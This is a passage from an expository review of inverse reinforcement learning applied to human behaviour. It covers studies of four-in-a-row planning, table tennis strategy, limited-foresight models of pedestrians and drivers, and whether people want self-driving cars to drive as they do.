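Barnes and colleagues used only trips that people made with navigation switched on, when the app was already suggesting a route. If a driver followed the suggestion without thinking, the trip would reflect how the app ranks routes rather than what the driver prefers. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they removed poor data, the algorithm would learn some rewards that don't match users' preferences.

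### A board game

In a board game, unlike in driving, there is an independent way to check whether a weight is right, because a computer can work out how good each position really is. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a variant of noughts and crosses played on a 4-by-9 board, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible positions, not counting finished games, so players can't think everything through.

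Their model scores each position with a weighted sum:

V(position) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(own pieces) − Σ wᵢφᵢ(opponent's pieces)

The five features are closeness to the centre, two connected pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The model multiplies the features of the player about to move by a constant, because that player can turn three in a row into a win immediately, while the opponent's three can still be blocked.

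The model then scores the positions after each possible move, drops moves that score far below the best one, and explores the most promising line further. In one example, a move for black scores 2.3 at first. White has a reply that leaves black with 0.3, so the model lowers the move's score to 0.3 and compares it with black's alternatives. To imitate human mistakes, the model also adds noise to the scores, ignores some features at random and occasionally makes a random move. In all, it has ten parameters for each player.

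The researchers infer weights from choices using a look-ahead, much as in inverse reinforcement learning, but these weights describe value rather than reward. The reward is already known, since the players want to win. The weight on three in a row measures how much a player thinks it helps them win, like the nine points given to a queen in chess. The weight can therefore be wrong, and a player can correct it with experience while still having the same goal.

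Forty people played against each other, and the researchers fitted the model to each person separately. It predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting, while a random guess on a half-full board would be right about 6% of the time. Comparisons with 22 other models showed that the weighted features, the look-ahead and the overlooked features were all essential. Thirty observers tried to tell the model's play from human play and were right only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

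People don't always make the same move in the same position, so no model could predict every move, and it is hard to say how good 40.8% is. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains neural networks on a very large collection of games to estimate the best score any model could reach.

Other measurements suggest that the model resembles how players think. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones (0.35 on average), and the squares it searched correlated with where players looked (0.54). Giving players more time per move lengthened the inferred look-ahead, as expected.

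They also followed 30 people through five sessions of practice. The players' ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use. Someone with a 90-point advantage should score about 63% against the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win. The model divides most of this improvement among three sources:

| What changed | Change per session | Points gained over the five sessions |
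|---|---|---|
| Length of look-ahead | 0.26 moves longer | 36 |
| Features overlooked | 1.2 percentage points fewer | 46 |
| Correlation of the weighted score with a position's true value | 0.007 lower | −7 |

These players improved by looking further ahead and missing less, but their weights got no better. The researchers also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game who had each played at least 100 games. These users also looked further ahead and missed less with practice, but their weights improved as well, perhaps because those weights started out worse than the laboratory players'.

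Van Opheusden and colleagues checked that their fitting method could distinguish a longer look-ahead from a change in the weights, but only for features in the model. If players learned to recognise a pattern that isn't one of those features, this could look like deeper planning in the fitted model. The researchers consider this impossible to rule out in theory, though they found the same effect in several versions of the model.

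Beginners may think quite differently from experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people new to a game quickly imagine how it will go, without searching far ahead. It contrasts them with an expert based on the four-in-a-row model, which searches about five moves deep.

### Table tennis

Table tennis players also want to win, but nobody has a good transition model of a human opponent. In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) avoided needing one by comparing players. They used motion capture to record matches between people of different skill, and described each shot by features such as the positions of the players and the ball. They left out spin and the habits of particular opponents.

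Abbeel and Ng's algorithm normally uses a planner to find rivals for the demonstrator's policy. Muelling and colleagues had no planner, so they used the less skilled players as the rivals, and looked for weights under which the expert scored higher than they did. One version of their method takes each situation the expert faced, finds the most similar situations that weaker players faced, and compares what happened over the next few strokes. It chooses the weights that maximise

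w·(μ_expert − μ_others) − λ‖w‖²

where μ_expert and μ_others are the feature totals, summed over all these situations, and the last term keeps the weights small. The solution is

w = (μ_expert − μ_others) / 2λ

Each weight is proportional to how much more of a feature the expert collected than the other players did in similar situations. Muelling and colleagues report that the resulting reward was enough to pick out the expert among players of different skill and to distinguish styles of play.

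This result is useful to a coach, but the weights may not show what the expert wants more than the other players do. A beginner might return the ball to the middle of the table because they can't reliably hit the corner. The expert would then get a positive weight for hitting corners, even though both players would like to hit them. Muelling and colleagues note that if they had an exact model of the game, a reward for winning the rally and a penalty for losing it might be enough. They add that it remains unclear whether players also learn subgoals. If players only want to win, these weights are closer to value than to reward, as in four-in-a-row.

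### Modelling limited foresight

After practice, the four-in-a-row players differed more in how far they looked ahead than in how they weighed the features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built limited foresight into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They recorded 52 people guiding a pedestrian across busy roads in a simulator and used existing recordings of 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway.

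Their method learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the drivers, and uses a learned estimate of value for all later steps. Another neural network sets how much each policy counts in each situation. A pedestrian might, for example, look only two steps ahead while dodging a car and ten steps ahead on an empty road.

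On road layouts and traffic it hadn't seen in training, the method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for the standard adversarial method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, which suggests that the better predictions came mainly from a better account of planning. Better predictions therefore don't necessarily mean that a method has learned more about what people want.

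### Comparing the weights with what people say

Researchers can also check recovered weights against people's own accounts of what they prefer. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* includes a survey of 21 students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh. The students chose among routes on four maps in six situations, such as the morning rush hour and just after snow. The map they knew best had seven routes, and no more than eight students favoured the same one in any situation. Only six students chose the same route in every situation. Two of the four commercial mapping services the researchers tried recommended a route that at most two students preferred.

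The students also rated what they liked and disliked about driving. Eighteen of the 21 liked motorways, but the group split over routes through unfamiliar areas: eight liked them, nine disliked them, and four didn't care. One set of weights for the whole group might put the value of an unfamiliar area near zero, which would look like indifference even though most of the students had a preference. The weights for the 25 taxi drivers combine their preferences in the same way, so those weights may not describe any single driver well.

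The survey can't test the taxi drivers' weights directly, because the students were different people and chose from a map without driving. The taxi drivers did rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly various things influenced their own routes. Accidents and roadworks had the highest averages, at 4.5 and 4.4. Sports events and the time of day both averaged about 4.3, and the weather 3.6.

None of these was among the 22 features of the original model. The richer model included accidents and time of day, and it predicted better when it used this kind of information, so the drivers' answers identified things that affected their choices. But *Navigate Like a Cabbie* doesn't compare the size of each inferred weight with the drivers' ratings. That would have been a stronger test, since a feature can improve predictions even if its weight is wrong.

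In the four-in-a-row study, another 40 people played against a computer, then rated their chances of winning from 84 positions on a seven-point scale. The model predicted each person's ratings from the weights and look-ahead it had inferred from that person's games. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.38, so the predictions accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult positions, and the same model correctly predicted only 58.6% of people's choices between two moves in such positions, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the mismatch in ratings may therefore reflect the difficulty of the positions rather than a difference between what people say and what they do.

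Players also tended to report looking fewer moves ahead than the four to six inferred from the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the later moves in the model's search are only loose plans, and that the search often continues after the choice of move is effectively settled. A rule that stops the search sooner shortens the inferred look-ahead. Comparing the model with players' reports revealed a weakness that its predictions alone would not have revealed.

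Kim and colleagues found that one of their measures of inferred look-ahead correlated with how anxious people said they were, and another with how often they said they acted on impulse. This is evidence that inferred look-ahead reflects something about the person beyond the task. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because the reward was shared and the comparison used only look-ahead. The pedestrian group also completed several questionnaires and choice tasks, on subjects from depression to risk. With that many comparisons, checking the correlations in a new group of people would be a better test.

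### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

If an algorithm inferred a driver's weights perfectly, a self-driving car using them should drive exactly as the driver would. Many researchers have assumed that owners want this. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by playing people's own driving back to them, without inferring any weights.

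Fifteen students drove a simulator along a 9.6-mile track. They later returned as passengers and rode through four of the same traffic situations with four different driving styles. One was aggressive, one was defensive, one copied another participant, and one copied the student's own driving. The researchers didn't tell the students that any of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering, because people in a trial run had recognised their own driving by their trouble with the brakes.

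The researchers scored how defensive each style was using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one situation. But when a slow car ahead forced them to change lanes and then merge back, several students had driven more cautiously than even the defensive car, and on average they preferred something bolder. One of them complained that a replay of their own driving "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

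Depending on the situation, between 46% and 67% of the students also failed to identify their own style. The style they thought was closest to their own correlated strongly with the one they preferred (0.86), but only weakly with how they had actually driven (0.40). They may have wanted a car that drove as they believed they did, or they may have decided which style they liked and then assumed it was their own.

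This was a small experiment with mostly young drivers, in a simulator that didn't move. They could choose among only four styles, so even the best of the four may not have been what they wanted. Still, the experiment shows how accurate weights could lead to a car that its owner dislikes. Horswill and McKenna, whose earlier work Basu and colleagues cite, found that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. If that applies here, the observer has left out an important feature, who is driving. Its weight can't be recovered from recordings of people at the wheel, because the person is always the driver in them. Another possibility is that people drive more aggressively than they would like to, out of habit or impatience, so the recordings contain a systematic error.

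The two explanations call for different remedies, but both remedies require information that the recordings lack. Basu and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of guidance from the user. Asking people whether the car should drive as they do would not be enough, because a student who said yes might have been thinking of a style quite different from the one they had demonstrated.
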